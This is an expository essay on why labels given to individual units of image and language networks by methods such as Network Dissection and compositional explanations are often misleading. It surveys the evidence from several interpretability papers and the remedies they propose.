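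Sometimes a unit's name describes the surroundings of what it detects rather than the thing itself. The best single concept for unit 22 is "river" (IoU 0.035), but its longer formulas add bridges, rope bridges, footbridges and aqueducts, and Mu and Andreas interpret the unit as "bridges, possibly over water". Unit 3 is an "auditorium" unit with an IoU of 0.094. Its ten-concept formula adds cinemas, silver screens, blackboards and lecture rooms, excludes ceilings and floors, and reaches 0.230. They interpret this unit as "screens", whereas a person relying on the name "auditorium" would look for rows of seats.

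### A visual property without a word

The three concepts in unit 102's formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", are unrelated in meaning, yet the formula's IoU is 0.12, twice that of unit 192. Mu and Andreas say that the unit detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no annotation. A cradle has bars, a fire escape has railings, and the unit presumably responds to a bus because of the uprights between its windows. Any word the method can assign to such a unit only names something that often has the property, so the label "cradle" would make most readers think of babies rather than rails.

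The idea that unit 102 responds to vertical rails is plausible, but less secure than "tall structures". The concept list contains "railing" and "fence", and both appear in other units' formulas, but neither is among the three terms for unit 102. That doesn't refute the idea, since many annotated railings may be horizontal or too thin in the picture to register. But the idea came from looking at the unit's pictures, so those pictures can't confirm it. Pictures of prison bars or a radiator would be a better test.

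The appendix has more examples. Unit 27 is named "cockpit", but Mu and Andreas read it as responding to dome-like things, including waves, tents and fountains. Unit 36 is named "boat", and they read it as "complex white structures". Unit 38 is named "lighthouse". Its longer formulas include water towers, as expected of a unit like 192, but also bullrings, batter's boxes, fairways and baseball fields, and Mu and Andreas read it as "things on grass". So the name "lighthouse" alone does not show whether a unit responds to height or to things on grass.

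### A name that is too broad

Unit 432 has the formula "attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed", with an IoU of 0.15. Mu and Andreas call this pattern specialization: the unit responds to part of what a Broden concept covers. "Attic" is a scene label, so taking away the floor and the bed leaves mainly walls and ceiling. The unit may simply respond to sloping roofs seen from inside. If so, the name "attic" correctly identifies the pictures that excite the unit but misidentifies where in them it responds. Unit 483, which responds more to water that isn't blue, is specialized differently, because its formula excludes a kind of water rather than part of a scene.

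A clearer case is Unit 870 in the language network, which fires roughly when the first sentence contains the word "man" and the second does not (the full formula has a few more terms and an IoU of 0.123). "Man" would be too broad a name, since the unit should mostly not fire when both sentences mention a man. The unit responds to a contrast between the sentences, which no single word expresses.

In the same network, seventeen units share the one-concept label "the first sentence contains a singular noun". Nearly every sentence describing a photograph contains one, so the label hardly narrows down when any of them will fire.

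### Several unrelated things

Mu and Andreas class units 314 and 439 as polysemantic. Unit 314 has the formula "operating room OR castle OR bathroom" (IoU 0.05), and unit 439 has "bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront" (IoU 0.08). Unit 21, in the appendix, has the one-word label "bookcase" (IoU 0.063) and the three-concept formula "bookcase OR fire station OR book" (IoU 0.098). The one-word label correctly describes part of the unit's firing, but an image that activates the unit may well show a fire station.

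A better concept list would probably not reveal what bookcases and fire stations have in common. The best evidence is a similar mixture found without any list. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit of InceptionV1, another image network, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered whether the three share some subtle feature and concluded that they do not. As well as looking at photographs, they used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image step by step until it excites the unit strongly. The resulting images contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Because the program makes only changes that raise the unit's activation, a shared property should have appeared by itself, without the cats and cars.

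A unit that mixes concepts may mainly detect one of them. Olah and colleagues found a unit in a middle layer of the same network that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car unit and spreads the response to cars over several units, many of which seem to be mainly dog detectors. "Dog" is the obvious name for one of these units and describes most of what it does, but gives readers no reason to look for its minor role in detecting cars.

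Mixtures are common in language models too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which the units of a small language model each fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. One remedy is to give a unit several names. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) break a language-model unit's activations into small components of meaning, group these into clusters, and write a separate explanation for each cluster. They then revise each explanation by checking it against the unit's activations. The resulting explanations track the activations much more closely than those from methods that write a single explanation in one pass. Some of that gain may come from having more descriptions to fit, as with the longer formulas.

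### How often each mismatch occurs

To find out how common these patterns are, Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 of the 512 units by hand, along with each unit's ten-concept formula. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

| Mu and Andreas's judgement | Units | Share of the 128 | Example |
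|---|---|---|---|
| A family of things with related names | 50 | 39% | 192, tall structures |
| A visual property shared by things with unrelated names | 28 | 22% | 102, vertical rails |
| A concept with exclusions | 10 | 8% | 432, attics without floor or bed |
| Unrelated things | 40 | 31% | 314, operating rooms, castles and bathrooms |

The authors made these judgements themselves. The paper gives no written rule for telling a meaningful combination from an unrelated one, and no measure of how often two people sorting the units separately would have agreed. The judges could also see the formula, which may have influenced what they looked for in the pictures. Sampling adds some uncertainty too, since 31% of 128 units is compatible with about 24% to 38% of the whole layer.

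The table also has no row for units whose one-word name was right. A unit that responded only to houses would have a formula full of words for houses, and would go into the first row. The 69% is therefore not the share of units with good names, and the 61% in the lower three rows only approximates the share with bad ones. The table does suggest that for roughly three units in ten, no single word would be an adequate name, however long the concept list.

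### Forty units in numerical order

Readers can check some of these judgements, because the appendix lists every unit from 0 to 39 with its one-concept, three-concept and ten-concept labels and a short interpretation by Mu and Andreas. They put 15 of the 40 units in the class of related names, 12 in the class of visual properties and 13 in the polysemantic class. None is a specialization, though the rate in the random sample would predict about three. The other proportions are close to those of the sample, as they should be when the same people judged both.

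For seven of the forty, the original name has disappeared from the three-concept formula altogether:

| Unit | One-concept label | Three-concept formula | Mu and Andreas's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shelf | Slum OR toilet OR pantry | Debris |
| 9 | Grass | Ball pit OR plaything OR kindergarten classroom | Grass, balls, other |
| 23 | Kitchen | Youth hostel OR stove OR galley | Vertical perspective lines |
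| 32 | Red | Fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | Red things |
| 34 | Bed | Child's room OR dorm room OR youth hostel | Beds and shelves |
| 37 | Corridor | Aeroplane cabin OR subway interior OR berth | Empty halls and rooms |
| 39 | Bed | Pool table OR pillow OR swimming pool | Flat surfaces |

A unit's single-concept name can be missing from its longer formula because beam search carries forward ten single concepts, and the winning formula may be built from one of the other nine. A name's absence doesn't always refute it, but it seems fair to treat "bed" as refuted for unit 39, because it was a poor guess at a unit that also fires on pool tables and swimming pools.

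For unit 32, by contrast, the one-word label "red" matches Mu and Andreas's conclusion that the unit responds to red things. The ten-concept formula replaces that label with a list of places that tend to have a lot of red in them, including throne rooms, telephone boxes, circus tents and buses. Although the list has the higher IoU, somebody who read only "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring" would understand the unit less well than somebody who read "red". "Grass" for unit 9 and "bed" for unit 34 are also part of the final human readings, although neither word is in the corresponding formula. A higher-scoring formula can therefore be the worse description, at least if one accepts the human readings.

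Five of the seven units are in the class of visual properties and two are in the polysemantic class. None of the 15 units in the class of related names lost its original label. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, because when a word is only a stand-in for a property, another stand-in for that property can easily replace it.

The score of a one-word label gives only a slight warning of which fault the label has. Across units 0 to 27, the average IoU of the single name is 0.067 in the class of related names, 0.049 in the class of visual properties and 0.047 in the polysemantic class. The ranges overlap so much that the score is of little use for any one unit. For example, "person" scores 0.072 for polysemantic unit 11, while "aqueduct" scores 0.042 for a unit that Mu and Andreas also read as "aqueducts".

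### Where an abstraction ends and a mixture begins

A visual property and a mixture are the hardest to tell apart, and the appendix shows how much the distinction depends on the person making it. Units 3 and 17 both have the one-word label "auditorium", and both three-concept formulas combine auditoriums, cinemas and a similar venue (a theatre for unit 3, a conference centre for unit 17). Yet Mu and Andreas interpret unit 3 as "screens" and class its concepts as having related names, while they interpret unit 17 as "flat areas" and class its concepts as sharing only a visual property. They interpret unit 15, "operating room OR hospital room OR cradle", as "beds" and also class it as a visual property, although "bed" is on the concept list.

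A unit can combine separately computed cases and still fit a single name. Olah and colleagues traced a unit that responds to dogs' heads facing either left or right. Over three layers, the network keeps a separate path for each direction, with each path inhibiting the other, and a later unit then responds to either. Internally, this unit is an OR of two cases, but "dog head" is still a good name for it. Olah and colleagues call any unit that responds to several different cases multifaceted, and reserve "polysemantic" for those whose cases are unrelated. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on judging which cases are unrelated. Operating rooms and bathrooms, for example, often have pale tiled walls, and an observer might stretch that similarity to include castles, as another expanse of pale, hard surface, which would move unit 314 up two rows in the table of 128.

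A better criterion is whether the description holds for new cases. If unit 102 responds to vertical rails, it should fire on rails in things that its formula doesn't mention, which it should not do if it is just a mixture of cradles, buses and fire escapes. Feature visualization is a version of this test because it could produce an image of a shared property alone, but for the cat-and-car unit it produced cats and cars.

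Another criterion is whether later layers need to distinguish the cases a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues think the network can store cars in its dog units because cars and dogs seldom appear together, so a later layer can use other units to determine which is present. On that account, later layers still need to tell a mixture's cases apart, whereas those that use the dog-head unit may not need to distinguish which way the head is facing. This criterion is attractive because it makes "unrelated" a fact about the network rather than the observer, but applying it means tracing the connections of every unit in question, which is far more work than reading a formula.

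The two criteria could give different results. Goh and colleagues (2021) reported units that respond to one subject in photographs, in drawings and in writing. A photograph of a thing and its written name share no shape or texture, so a search for a shared visual property would find none, which would suggest that the unit responds to a mixture of things. But the photograph and the name have the same meaning, and it may well be useful for a network to treat them alike. The subject's name is a good label for such a unit, as long as readers don't take it to mean only photographs.

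The two faults have different remedies. When a unit responds to an abstraction, a better word fixes the name, and readers can then use it to predict how the unit will respond to inputs that nobody has tried yet. A unit that responds to a mixture needs a list of what it responds to, which is only as good as the search that produced it and can't be used to predict responses to anything not on it.

### One set of pictures, five readings

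The images that most excite a unit often don't show which fault its name has. For example, a hypothetical unit labelled "dog" might have fifteen strongest images that are all dogs' faces seen from the front. The label may be correct. But the same images would also top the list if the unit responded to furry animals in general and dogs happened to excite it most, or if it responded to two dark spots above a third, like eyes and a nose. It might respond to dogs' faces but not to the rest of the dog. Or it might respond strongly to dogs and more weakly to cars.

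Four further pictures would tell these possibilities apart:

| What the invented unit responds to | What is wrong with "dog" | Cat's face | Wall socket with three dark holes | Dog from behind | Car from the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Nothing | No | No | Fires | No |
| Furry animals | Names one member of a family | Fires | No | Fires | No |
| Two dark spots above a third | Stands in for a visual property | Fires | Fires | No | No |
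| Dogs' faces only | Too broad | No | No | No | No |
| Dogs and cars | One of several unrelated things | No | No | Fires | Fires |

No two rows are the same, so the four pictures would identify the fault if these were the only possibilities. None of them shows a dog's face, so none would be among the unit's fifteen strongest images. Someone trying to confirm the label would probably collect more dogs' faces, and all five versions of the unit would fire on those.

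## Why the procedure can choose a poor name

Network Dissection uses a fixed set of pictures to score every word in a fixed list by IoU, then names the unit after the highest-scoring word. It can't go on to test a unit labelled "dog" with new pictures, such as a wall socket or a dog seen from behind. Each step of the procedure can produce a poor name, and most of the remedies researchers have proposed fix only one step.

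### Words missing from the list

Some concept always scores highest, even when every concept fits badly, so a unit whose concept isn't on the list gets the nearest one that is. This is how a unit for vertical rails got the label "cradle". Bau and colleagues give a milder example from the fourth layer of AlexNet, where their method gives the label "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

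Some units respond to things that nobody would think of listing. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) searched for units that behave unlike the rest of their layer. Their program generates images that strongly excite each unit, measures how similarly the units respond to one another's images, and picks out the outliers. One was unit 154 of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. The images generated for this unit contain shapes like Chinese characters. When the researchers pasted random Chinese characters onto copies of ordinary pictures, a marked picture excited the unit more than an unmarked one 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.94).

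ImageNet has no class for watermarks, although some of its photographs carry them, and earlier work had linked Chinese watermarks to the class "carton". When Bykov and colleagues fed the images generated for unit 154 and its neighbours back into the network, "carton" was among the classes it predicted most often, along with "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". A method limited to ImageNet's class names might well call the unit "carton", which would not lead readers to expect it to respond to a watermarked photograph of a dog.

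Such a unit can also keep its behaviour when the network is retrained for a different task. Unit 427 of another ImageNet network, DenseNet-121, responds to Latin lettering, with an AUC of 0.84. After Bykov and colleagues retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, the unit's AUC for lettering was still 0.81. A list of medical findings has no entry for lettering, so the procedure would name the unit after some finding that tends to appear alongside lettering. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a unit in a pneumonia model appears to detect lung opacity but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its X-rays.

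The list can also include concepts that the network is unlikely to detect. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, trained linear classifiers to recognise each Broden concept from the final features of a ResNet-18. The median average precision, adjusted so that rare and common concepts are comparable, was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that such concepts are supposed to explain. A linear classifier can put all its weight on one unit, so if it does badly with every unit available, no single unit is likely to be a reliable sign of that concept, whatever its label.

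### Pictures missing from the probing dataset

The threshold always keeps the top 0.5% of a unit's own activations, so a watermark unit tested on pictures without watermarks would still have a mask, unless its activation was zero almost everywhere. The mask would cover whatever activated the unit slightly, and the method would name the unit after that. Something similar presumably happened when a unit in the bird-species network was labelled "pool table" on pictures of rooms and streets.

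Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much the choice of pictures matters. They took a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and ran Network Dissection on it twice, once with the 19,733 pictures from ADE20K and once with the 10,103 from Pascal, another part of Broden. Of the 123 units they labelled both ways, 60 got very different names. The paper prints ten of the 123, the first five as examples of agreement and the rest as examples of disagreement:

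| Unit | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | Potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 181 | Plant | Potted plant | 0.068 | 0.140 |
| 318 | Computer | TV | 0.079 | 0.251 |
| 386 | Autobus | Bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 435 | Runway | Aeroplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 185 | Chair | Horse | 0.077 | 0.153 |
| 239 | Pool table | Horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
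| 257 | Tent | Bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 384 | Washer | Bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 446 | Pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |

Every label in the table clears the 0.04 cut-off, so a reader given only one of the two labels for each unit would see ten "detectors" and have no reason to doubt them. The two collections also have different word lists, as "autobus" and "bus" suggest, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change comes from the pictures alone.

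The units might simply be polysemantic, with each collection revealing a different concept that the unit responds to. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this and reply that the label from one collection usually scores below 0.04 in the other. That low score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a concept's score depends heavily on how common the concept is. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20K. Suppose a dog fills a tenth of any picture it appears in, and a unit fires on a fifth of all dog pixels in both collections. Dogs then cover 1.2% of Pascal's pixels and the IoU for "dog" is 0.16. In ADE20K they cover 0.05% and the IoU is 0.02. The unit responds to dogs equally in both, but it would be labelled a dog detector only when tested on Pascal. For some of the 60 changed names, the old and new names may therefore both be correct, each describing part of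 what the unit responds to.

The choice of image collection also affects methods that don't name single units. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues found the direction in the network's activations that best indicates the concept, once using ADE20K and once using Pascal. Both directions worked well as classifiers but were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08 (identical directions would have 1, unrelated ones about 0). They also explained scene classes as weighted sums of concepts. The explanation for ice-hockey arenas included grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20K, but playthings and roads with Pascal.

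Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. For a scene network, this means trusting ADE20K over Pascal, and so naming unit 239 "pool table" rather than "horse", although "horse" has more than twice the IoU. The advice is sensible but hard to follow because, as they acknowledge, very few large datasets have concept labels. They also tested each method on only one network, so their finding that about half the names change may not hold for other networks.

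### A ceiling on the score

The size of a concept limits its IoU before the unit's behaviour comes into it. Suppose that the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers a share *a*. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

IoU ≤ min(*a*, 0.005) / max(*a*, 0.005)

| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU |
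|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.025 |

A concept on 10% of the pixels can't score above 0.05, even if the unit never fires outside it. A concept on more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels can't pass the cut-off at all. In practice, this limits the scores of colours. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels and can't score above 0.055. The maximum is lower still for more common colours.

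The ceiling can push a label from a broad concept to a narrow one. Suppose a unit responds to grey, in a collection where grey covers 20% of the pixels. Its mask holds the strongest 0.5% of its activations, all on grey things, and "grey" scores 0.025. Elephants cover 0.1% of the pixels, and a third of that area falls inside the mask. "Elephant" scores 0.059, so the procedure chooses it, although 93% of the mask lies on other things. Bau and colleagues would count this unit as an elephant detector.

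The formula needs one correction. The method sums only over pictures annotated for the concept's category, so *a* has to be the concept's share of those pictures. Broden has 468 scenes, so if each scene-annotated picture has one scene label, the average scene covers about 0.21% of the scene-annotated pictures, which gives a ceiling of 0.43. Dividing the average scene's 38 pictures by all of Broden's roughly 60,000 would instead give a share of 0.06% and a ceiling of 0.13. The mask's share may also need correcting, because it is 0.5% only over the whole dataset. If the unit fires more readily in the scene-annotated pictures than elsewhere, the mask's actual share of them should replace 0.005 in the formula.

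*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes a common complaint about Network Dissection, that the 0.04 IoU cut-off is surprisingly low and unexplained, and that even the best example units in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 30%. Both points are fair, but a low IoU doesn't always mean a bad match. For a concept that covers a tenth of the pixels, a unit with an IoU of 0.05 can have perfect precision, meaning that every pixel it highlights belongs to the concept.

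Dividing each IoU by its ceiling doesn't solve the problem. The invented "grass" and "saddle" units from earlier both have an IoU of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.05, so both would get a perfect 1, even though one fires only on its concept and the other almost always fires elsewhere.

### Near ties

Bau and colleagues note that one unit might detect several concepts, but they keep only the top-ranked one, so the reader can't tell whether it ranked first by a wide or narrow margin. For unit 483, "water" scored well above "river", but in the invented example of three kinds of sports ground, "bullring" scored only 0.005 higher than "pitch".

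Yan and colleagues worked out how many pictures it takes to trust such a difference. They treat the probing dataset as a random sample and ask how far a measured score can be from the score on all possible pictures. For IoU, with probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

where *n* counts only the inputs on which the unit fires or the concept is present. If the guarantee has to hold for a whole list of concepts at once, δ is divided by the length of the list. With the 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used, 95% certainty and 500 such pictures, the bound is 0.10, which is more than the average score in their layer. (Pixels in the same picture are too much alike to count as separate observations, so pictures are the fairer unit here.) Bounds like this allow for the worst case. But even by the ordinary formula for the standard error of a proportion, an IoU of 0.05 from 500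 pictures is uncertain by about 0.01, twice the gap between "bullring" and "pitch".

A poor name can get a high rating even on a steadier score. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy (the share of inputs on which unit and concept agree) settled fastest of the five scores they compared. One of their simulated concepts appears in one input in a thousand, and the unit fires on 5% of inputs. Less than 2% of the unit's firing falls on the concept, so the concept would be a terrible name for it. Accuracy is still 95%, because on most inputs the concept is absent and the unit doesn't fire.

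Reporting the runner-up and the margin would require no extra scoring, since the method has already computed every score. If the next few names score almost as high and are similar in meaning, like "pitch" and "volleyball court", the chosen name is probably too narrow. If they score almost as high but are unrelated, the unit may respond to a mixture or to a property that isn't on the list. A large margin at least shows that the choice didn't depend on a few photographs. Yan and colleagues resample the probing dataset many times, relabel the unit each time, and return a set of concepts that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so it doesn't help if the right concept was never on the list or if the pictures are of the wrong kind.

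### Free text instead of a list

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, do away with the list. They showed people the fifteen strongest pictures for each of 20,000 units from seven networks, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. They then trained a captioning model on the 60,000 answers. For a new unit, their method, MILAN, looks for a description *d* of the fifteen marked pictures *E* that maximises

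log p(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log p(*d*)

The first term is high if a person would probably describe these pictures that way. The second lowers the score of descriptions that people give to many different units, so "text on screens" can score higher than plain "text". MILAN describes one unit as responding to splashes of water, which Broden has no label for.

On four networks, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for similarity to human ones, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection and 0.01 to 0.03 for compositional formulas. The formulas may have scored near zero largely because they use operators such as AND NOT, which people don't use to describe pictures. But the people had seen the same kind of evidence as MILAN, fifteen pictures per unit, so the result shows that MILAN describes pictures as people would, not that the unit fires on other pictures that fit the description. MILAN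 also makes mistakes that a fixed list of concepts would make less likely. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, compared the methods by prediction instead. They gave each label to a separate model, SigLIP, which estimates how likely a picture is to show a given phrase. Those estimates served as predictions of the unit's activation on pictures that had played no part in fitting their own explanations, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

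| Labelling method | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-18 trained on scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.156 |
| Linear explanation, from dataset labels | 0.292 | 0.339 |
| Linear explanation, from SigLIP's estimates | 0.377 | 0.437 |

MILAN does worse than Network Dissection on both networks. Neither method was likely to do well, because the test covers the whole range of activations and both methods aim to describe only the strongest. But if missing words were the main reason for bad names, MILAN's free text should have predicted activations better than Network Dissection's fixed list.

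### Weighted sums of concepts

The last two rows of the table show Oikarinen and Weng's own remedy, the linear explanation, which predicts a unit's activation as a weighted sum such as *w*₁ × P(dog) + *w*₂ × P(pet), where P is the probability that the picture shows the concept. The method first fits weights for all the concepts at once, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. It then builds a short explanation from the strongest candidates, adding one concept at a time until it has ten or another would bring little improvement. It fits the weights on 70% of the pictures and computes the final score on a separate 20%, which helps protect against overfitting. The compositional formulas lacked this protection.

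This removes two of the errors. Close rivals can all appear, each with its weight, so the method doesn't have to pick one by a tiny margin. It also uses the raw activations instead of a mask, so the IoU ceiling doesn't apply. The result still depends on the list of words, although the SigLIP version uses a long list that combines class names, Broden's concepts and 6,800 English nouns. It also still depends on the pictures, but Oikarinen and Weng follow the advice about similar data by using validation pictures from the network's own dataset.

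A correlation of 0.377 is three times what Network Dissection achieves, but it accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the units' activations in the ResNet-50 with the predicted ones and measured how much of the network's performance remained. On a scale where 0 is what a constant average activation would achieve and 1 is perfect, linear explanations scored 0.07 at best and Network Dissection labels scored 0.02. They used SigLIP models both to help produce the better explanations and to evaluate them, which could favour those explanations, but the advantage persisted when they used a model from another family for the evaluation.

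Longer labels also take more effort to read. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the concepts present in a picture when they had eight to check, and 57% when they had 32. A reader can probably manage ten weighted concepts for one unit, but hardly for each of 512 units.

### Candidates tested on new pictures

Bai and colleagues' method, Describe-and-Dissect, addresses accidental associations in the probing dataset. One model captions the pictures that excite the unit most, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten new pictures for each candidate, and the method checks which candidate's pictures excite the unit most. If the original pictures all show dogs in snow, "dog" and "snow" can both be candidates, and new pictures of each can show which one excites the unit.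 The method can also give a polysemantic unit several labels. In a large survey, people picked its description as the best more than twice as often as the strongest rival method's.

The candidate names still come from captions of the pictures in the original dataset that activate the neuron most strongly, so no generated picture will show a watermark unless a caption mentioned one. The final score also multiplies each candidate's rank by how closely its generated pictures resemble the original ones. This favours candidates that match the contents of the original dataset, although the generated pictures were partly meant to reduce dependence on that dataset.

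Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, choose names from a list of about two million classes from Wikipedia. For each of the 64 units in a late layer of a scene network, they collected pictures that activate the unit strongly and pictures that barely activate it. They then used a logical inference program to search for the class, or pair of classes, that best separates the two groups, as measured by coverage, the share of pictures that fall on the correct side.

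The best label for every active unit had a coverage above 0.96, but Dalal and colleagues treated the labels as hypotheses and tested them on new pictures from Google Images. A label passed if at least 80% of the pictures found with it activated the unit, and only 20 of the 64 units had a label that passed. The label of unit 58, "Plank, casserole", had a coverage of 0.998 on the original pictures, but fewer than 4% of the new ones activated the unit. The procedure has two million classes to choose from, so some pair of classes will separate almost any two groups of pictures.

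(The paper gives the bar for activation as 80% of the unit's maximum, but its figures don't fit this. For unit 1, that bar is 8.72, and 43 of 47 pictures supposedly reach it with a mean activation of 4.17. The percentages match the reported medians only if they count any activation above zero, a much easier test.)

The size of the list is also somewhat misleading, because pictures connect to its two million classes only through the objects that ADE20K's annotators marked in them. The hierarchy can supply a broader term for a marked object, such as "edifice", which helps when a name is too narrow. But it can't supply "vertical rails" or "watermark", because nobody marked those.

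A name that is too narrow can also pass the test, because the rule doesn't take into account how often a unit responds to pictures of other things. "Building" passed for unit 0 because 89% of its pictures activated the unit, but so did 72% of the pictures for other labels. For unit 43, "central reservation", the strip between the lanes of a motorway, passed with 96%, compared with 85% for the other labels. A statistical test on a further batch of pictures found a significant difference for all 20 labels except "building", but a statistically significant difference can still be small.

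The runners-up often scored almost as high as the chosen label. For unit 1, "crosswalk" had a coverage of 0.994 and "bushes" 0.993. On new pictures, the unit activated for 89% of the crosswalk pictures, 48% of the bush pictures and 29% of the pictures for other labels. So "crosswalk" was the better name, although a margin of 0.001 gave no reason to think so, and the name leaves out the unit's weaker response to bushes.

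## What a unit does below its strongest responses

Network Dissection names a unit after the top 0.5% of its activations, and MILAN's descriptions are based on fifteen pictures per unit, but the network uses every activation to compute its answer. In the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas studied, the last convolutional layer turns each picture into 512 maps of 49 values, or about 25,000 numbers. On average, only 125 of these exceed their unit's threshold.

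Weak responses at many positions can count for more than a strong response at one. The network averages each map over its 49 positions before it computes a score for each kind of scene. If a unit reaches 10 at one position of a picture and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.20. If it reaches only 1 in another picture, but does so at 30 positions, its average is 0.61. A label based on responses above a threshold of 5 would reflect only the first picture, although the second has three times the effect.

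### A formula for each range

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extend Mu and Andreas's method to the whole range of a unit's activations:

1. Collect all the unit's non-zero activations over the probing dataset.
2. Sort them into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts numbers close to each other in the same group. The smallest and largest values in a group mark the ends of a range.
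3. For each range, take the pixels where the activation falls inside it as the mask, and use beam search to find the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU.

Each unit therefore gets five formulas, with up to fifteen concepts between them. La Rosa and colleagues also tried ten and fifteen ranges, but the scores fell slightly and fewer than 30% of the labels were new. Their main results are for the last layer of a ResNet-18, with ADE20K as the probing dataset:

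| Range of activations | Mean IoU | Precision | Recall | Units with an unspecific label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | 15% | 18% | not given |

The lowest range has the best labels by IoU, but most of them are unions of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur from unit to unit. To find out why, La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, and every range, including the highest, got labels of this kind. The search therefore returns such labels when it finds no pattern, and they score high only because a large mask overlaps well with large concepts. La Rosa and colleagues call ranges with such labels "unspecialized".

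The same check supports the longer formulas for strong activations. If the search could find something as specific as a list of sports grounds in noise, it should have found similar formulas for the untrained units too. But La Rosa and colleagues don't report the IoU of those units, so the check doesn't show how much of the longer formulas' gain comes from flexibility.

Above the lowest activation range, the labels soon become specific. La Rosa and colleagues report that weaker activations commonly go with general concepts, such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones with particular objects. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets throughout, but in more specific settings as the activation rises. They also find that the weaker activations often surround the object that the stronger ones fall on. Some of this may be an artefact of enlarging a coarse activation map, because interpolation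 puts a ring of intermediate values around every peak, and the ring covers whatever is next to the object.

In other units the concepts change altogether. Unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random units by hand and judged that about 85% respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, though they warn that this judgement is subjective. Mu and Andreas found 31% when they looked only at the strongest activations. The increase is probably real, but 85% may well be too high, partly because five formulas give more chances of an unrelated concept than one does, and it is hard to see how a union of colours could count as related to anything.

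The ResNet-18 layer sets all negative activations to zero, but La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer of DenseNet-161 that keeps them. There the unspecific labels move to the middle range, which contains the values near zero. In that range 95% of units have an unspecific label, compared with 5% in both the lowest and the highest range. Strongly negative activations are thus about as specific as strongly positive ones, but a label based on the top 0.5% doesn't reflect them.

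### One unit from top to bottom

Oikarinen and Weng studied unit 136, from the last group of layers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They divided the range between zero and the unit's maximum activation into eight equal steps and counted which classes of picture fall into each. The top steps contain mostly snow and skiing, and the unit's linear explanation gives large weights to "snowmobile" (2.78), "ski" (2.60) and "sled" (1.97). The lower steps contain mostly dogs and similar animals, which are left out of descriptions based only on the strongest activations. By contrast, unit 140 of the same network responds to different kinds of bird at different levels, so "bird" is a fair name throughout its range.

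Oikarinen and Weng conclude that unit 136 has two distinct roles. However, they counted responses by the class of the whole picture, so the count can't distinguish a response to a dog from a response to the snow around it. If many of the dogs are huskies in winter, the unit may respond only to snow, and less strongly when a dog covers some of the snow. Photographs of dogs on grass would help show whether the unit also responds to dogs.

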